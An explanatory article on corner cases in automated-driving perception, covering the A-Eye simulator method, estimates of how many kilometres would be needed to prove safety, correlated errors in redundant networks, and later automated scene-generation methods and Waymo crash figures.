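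A car with several experts has to pick the right one. Kowol and colleagues suggest using the car's GPS position, which would work for left-hand traffic but not for sudden fog. The thesis proposes another network that first classifies the scene. A wrong choice could be dangerous, because in clear weather the fog expert's pedestrian IoU was only 0.074 and the night expert's was 0.292. The students drove with each expert only in the weather it was trained for, so the experts' count of one corner case doesn't include any caused by choosing the wrong expert.

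## What corner cases can add to a proof of safety, 2021 to 2026

In the 2023 experiments, the students drove on the fog expert for two hours without a corner case. A network that caused one every 40 minutes on average would still have had about a 5% chance of causing none in that time. The rarer a failure is, the longer people have to drive without seeing it before the result is good evidence of safety, and fatal accidents are very rare.

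Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...*, calculated what it would take to prove that an automated car is safe. Their standard came from the ethics committee of the German transport ministry, which wrote in 2017 that approving automated systems is justifiable only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers.

### How far a car would have to drive

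Let p be the probability that the car has a fatal accident in any one kilometre. The probability that it drives N kilometres without one is (1 − p)^N. If p were as high as the tolerable limit p_tol, a long clean record would be unlikely. To bring that probability down to α, the car has to drive at least this many kilometres:

N = −ln(α) / p_tol

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3.

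In Germany in 2019, one person died for every 250 million kilometres driven. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that people will expect robots to be at least ten times safer than that. They also allow perception errors to account for at most half of the remaining risk, since other parts of a car can fail too. Together, these assumptions make the target 20 times stricter, or one death in 5 billion kilometres, so the test distance is about 15 billion kilometres. Driving that far would take 34,000 cars a year at 50 km/h, day and night. One fatal accident during the test would raise the distance to about 24 billion kilometres.

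Testing perception also requires labelled images. At one image every ten metres, 15 billion kilometres of driving produce 1.5 trillion images. Even if each image took only five minutes to label at the German minimum wage, the labelling would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Gottschalk and colleagues call their factors rough, but this estimate uses the lenient ones, and their strictest assumptions require about 15,000 times as many images. They conclude that direct proof of safety is largely infeasible.

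Retraining on new corner cases makes the problem worse because it changes the network. Kilometres driven with the old version don't automatically count as evidence that the new one is safe.

### Why a second network does not settle it

Engineers often meet strict targets through redundancy. Suppose a car has two networks and fails only when both miss the same pedestrian. If their errors are independent, the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Each network then needs to fail no more than once in about 71,000 kilometres, and testing both takes roughly 520,000 kilometres in total instead of 15 billion.

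Errors that tend to occur together undo most of this saving. If each network fails with probability p_sub and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

p_system ≈ ρ × p_sub + p_sub²

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the required distance from 520,000 to about 370 million kilometres.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured far higher correlations between the errors of pairs of small networks trained to recognise handwritten letters or simple photographs. The correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs when the two networks shared their training data, design and method of setting the initial weights. It was still 0.58 and 0.65 when all three differed, and almost all of the reduction came from the different training data. Penalising shared errors brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy on the letters fell from 91% to about 72%.

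Giving each network a different view of the same object worked better. When five networks were shown three-dimensional digits from different angles, the average correlation was about 0.25. Even the lowest correlations in these experiments would reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most. Proving that two networks are independent enough would also take about as much data as the original test.

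These were toy problems, and cameras and radar differ more than two views of a digit do. In the thesis, Kowol recommends combining different sensors because no collection of corner cases will cover every unknown object or combination of circumstances. Redundancy may well make a car safer, but it would still be hard to prove by how much.

### Leaving out the harmless kilometres

Corner cases look like a shortcut because most of the 15 billion kilometres would be uneventful. If engineers could test only the dangerous images, they would have far less testing to do.

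Gottschalk and colleagues considered such a discount but rejected it, because cars with automated driving functions have had fatal accidents in situations that people would have considered safe. They cite an American investigation of a partly automated sport utility vehicle that hit a crash attenuator, a cushion in front of a road barrier. Anyone who discards images as harmless assumes that they can tell in advance where the system will fail. Gottschalk and colleagues leave open whether research on corner cases might one day justify discarding images, and they suggest that corner-case detectors could help choose test data.

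A-Eye partly avoids the objection because the safety driver watches what the car does and doesn't have to sort scenes by how dangerous they look. If the network mistook a barrier for open road and the car headed towards it, the safety driver would brake, even if the street had looked harmless. But the rig records nothing if the semantic driver correctly guesses what a garbled patch represents.

A larger difficulty is that a collection of failures contains no information about how often they would happen on real roads. A car's overall risk per kilometre is a sum over all kinds of scene:

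R = Σ fᵢ × qᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often a scene of kind i occurs per kilometre, and qᵢ is the probability that the system causes a fatal accident in such a scene.

Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in front of a steep slope once every million kilometres and kills the person half the time, while all other scenes cause one fatal accident every 10 million kilometres. If retraining cuts the share of these encounters that are fatal from a half to a tenth, the total falls from six fatal accidents per 10 million kilometres to two. If the slope scene occurs only once every 100 million kilometres, the same retraining lowers the total from 1.05 to 1.01. The same improvement in the network therefore reduces the risk by two thirds or by 4%, depending on how often the scene occurs.

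A-Eye measures neither factor. The researchers chose how many pedestrians to put on each map, and CARLA moved them, so the frequencies in the simulator are not those of any real town. The rig saved only the scenes that ended in a takeover, so to estimate qᵢ, Kowol and colleagues would also have had to count the similar scenes that the car passed safely and estimate how many takeovers prevented a fatal accident.

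The sum also requires a complete list of the kinds of scene, and corner cases don't form a stable list. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* points out that one earlier scheme treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some BMW and Daimler systems operate only in traffic jams. That paper defines corner cases by what the training data lacks, so a scene stops being one once engineers train on it. But training on a scene doesn't make it safe, and after Kowol and colleagues added their corner cases to the training data, the pedestrian IoU in similar scenes was still only 0.57.

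### Finding faults, improving training and estimating risk

Corner cases can help engineers find faults, improve training or estimate risk. Only the risk estimate depends on how often the scenes occur on real roads. Kowol and colleagues justify A-Eye by its use in finding faults and improving training.

One scene is enough to reveal a fault that engineers need to know about, such as a network failing to detect a pedestrian in front of a slope, however rare the scene is. The rig produced a dangerous scene every few kilometres without endangering anyone, and the perception errors in those scenes mattered for driving. Because CARLA can replay each scene, engineers can also check whether a later network handles it.

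Dangerous scenes are so rare on the road that training data matching their real frequency would contain almost none. It therefore makes sense to add them deliberately, especially since scenes found with a poor network also helped fully trained networks. The measured benefit over simply adding pedestrians was small, but the case for adding dangerous scenes doesn't depend on the 50 from 2022. A manufacturer could repeat the search with each new network and look for whatever it still gets wrong.

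Both uses can support a safety argument, though neither gives the probability of a fatal accident. Gottschalk and colleagues accept indirect evidence if someone carefully checks the assumptions behind it, and they see value in experiments that show one AI system is safer than another. A record of faults found and repaired is indirect evidence. It cannot show how many faults remain, and if a search stops finding new ones, the search may have become less effective.

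Gottschalk and colleagues noted in 2021 that recent German legislation on testing automated driving under human supervision covered the sensing equipment but set no minimum performance for the AI that interprets its data.

### From CARLA to real streets

Kowol and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their set-up could also work in the real world, and Kowol's thesis describes how to do this with a driving-school car, which has two sets of controls. A camera would send its images to a computer in the car, which would segment them and show the result to the semantic driver through virtual-reality glasses. The safety driver would take the instructor's role. Kowol says the first trials should be at low speed on closed ground.

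Such a car would supply real images on closed ground or public roads. Only public roads would also show how often corner cases really occur, but driving there brings back the danger that led Kowol to choose a simulator. An instructor can usually correct a learner who sees the road, but a driver who sees only coloured patches could swerve without warning.

The real car would also lack the labels that CARLA generates automatically. Gottschalk and colleagues cite up to 90 minutes for labelling every pixel of one image by hand. At that rate, the 30 images from a single intervention would take 45 hours, and the 1,500 images from the first campaign would take 2,250 hours.

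Kowol also suggests making the simulated images look real with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. CARLA's labels would still fit the altered images if every object stayed in place.

That condition is hard to meet. *Street View Generation*, a project page of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), explains that standard diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, alter the layout of a scene. If this moves or removes a pedestrian, the label marks a person where there is none. KIT is developing a method that preserves the layout better. This would help with A-Eye's image quality but not with its unnatural movements, since a pedestrian who walks stiffly in CARLA would walk just as stiffly in a more realistic picture.

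*Strong but simple* (Hümmer, Schwonberg and colleagues, 2023), which Gottschalk co-wrote, gives an idea of how large the gap is. A network trained only on images from the video game GTA5 reached an mIoU of 0.65 on the real street images of Cityscapes, compared with 0.86 for training on real Cityscapes images. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different test images and training settings.

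The score of 0.65 was already a large improvement. The network had first learned from pictures and captions collected from the internet (vision-language pre-training), and a comparable network that had first learned from labelled pictures alone scored only 0.49. A network pre-trained this way and then trained on Cityscapes, which contains no bad weather, scored 0.78 on photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A-Eye's much smaller baseline network scored only about 0.2 in fog and at night. Better pre-training may therefore remove many of the gaps A-Eye is designed to find before anyone has to search for them.

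In the MATH+ profile, Gottschalk describes vision-language models as a way to make perception more stable and recommends gradually widening the conditions for automated driving. He has also continued to work on objects missing from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which he wrote with Shoeb and Nowzad, reviews methods for spotting unknown obstacles on the road.

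Another of his projects aimed to generate counterfactual street scenes, which show how a situation might have looked if something had been different. Such a generator could in principle add a pedestrian to a photograph of an empty street. MATH+'s *Convolutional Brenier Generative Networks* lists the project's achievements from January 2024 to December 2025 as a new type of image generator, with a mathematical theory behind it, and a method for restoring damaged images. The examples show toys, faces and cats, and the results include no street scenes.

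### Searching without drivers

Little published work builds directly on A-Eye. The clearest example is *Corner Cases Generation for Virtual Scenario-based Testing of CNN-based Autonomous Driving Function* (Gao and Reuss, 2024). Gao and Reuss say A-Eye motivated their study, but they criticise it and similar methods as inefficient and insufficiently automated, and their own method uses no human drivers.

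To test a network that finds lane markings in CARLA images, a program varied six properties of the scene: the curve of the road, brightness, the direction of the sun, fog, water on the road and dirt on the lens. The program received a reward whenever the network failed to find the lane, so it learned which changes cause failures. Of 20,000 scenes generated this way, 56% were corner cases, compared with 24% of randomly generated scenes.

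No pair of drivers could test 20,000 scenes at that speed. But Gao and Reuss count every badly recognised lane as a corner case, whether or not it would endanger anyone, and a program rewarded for each failure may produce many variations of the same one. The program can also vary only the six properties they gave it, whereas A-Eye's drivers could run into problems nobody had thought to list.

More recent methods use world models, which learn from recordings how traffic develops. *CounterScene* (2026) starts with a safe recorded scene, identifies the vehicle whose behaviour kept the scene safe and changes that behaviour. In one example, a car that had yielded at a junction cuts in instead, forcing the test car to brake hard. This method complements A-Eye because it creates dangerous traffic, which mainly tests how a car reacts, while A-Eye looks for ordinary traffic that becomes dangerous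 because the network misperceives it.

Generated scenes still need checking. *TrafficImag* (2026) tested whether video generators can produce a requested change to a roadside traffic scene, such as a particular car turning left while another stays put. A plain text request succeeded in 23% of cases. An automatically produced, detailed plan of who should move where raised this to 55%, and correcting the plan's mistakes raised it to 63%. At that rate, more than a third of the videos would be wrong, and a safety test that used them unchecked would be misleading.

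People still decide what to look for. *Gen-NCAP*, a simulator that generates corner cases, lets users describe a scenario in text, and AI models create the objects and place them in the scene. The user has to imagine the danger beforehand, whereas A-Eye's safety driver only has to recognise it.

### Cars without a segmented image

Gen-NCAP tests end-to-end driving systems, in which a single network turns camera images into driving decisions. Such a system may never produce the segmented images that a semantic driver needs. A safety driver could still supervise the car, but an intervention would no longer distinguish perception errors from errors in the driving policy.

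*What Do They See?* (2026) tests models that process images and language and output driving actions. An image editor removes one object at a time from a street photograph and fills the gap realistically. If removing a pedestrian changes the model's decision, the pedestrian influenced it. The model may have overlooked a pedestrian standing in the road if its decision stays the same without them. Like A-Eye, this method examines which perceptions matter for driving, but it needs no driver. However, something else has to find the objects first, and a changed decision is not necessarily safe.

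Driverless taxis provide the most direct evidence about complete cars, because they encounter scenes as often as those scenes occur in real traffic. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that the taxi company Waymo published for more than 22 million miles driven up to June 2024. Compared with human drivers in similar surroundings, Waymo's cars had 84% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated and 73% fewer that caused injuries.

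Those miles make about 35 million kilometres, far short of 15 billion. At the German rate of 2019, human drivers would have caused 0.14 deaths over that distance, so a car only as safe as they are would have had about an 87% chance of causing none. Injuries are more than a hundred times as common as deaths, so a fleet can show a reduction in injuries much sooner.

The figures also cover the whole car, including its sensors and driving policy, and don't show which scenes its perception handles badly. Researchers could use A-Eye's method to look for those scenes and the fleet's recordings to see how often they occur. Shimanuki and colleagues note that leading companies keep much of their safety methodology secret, which makes it hard for university researchers to combine the method with the recordings.
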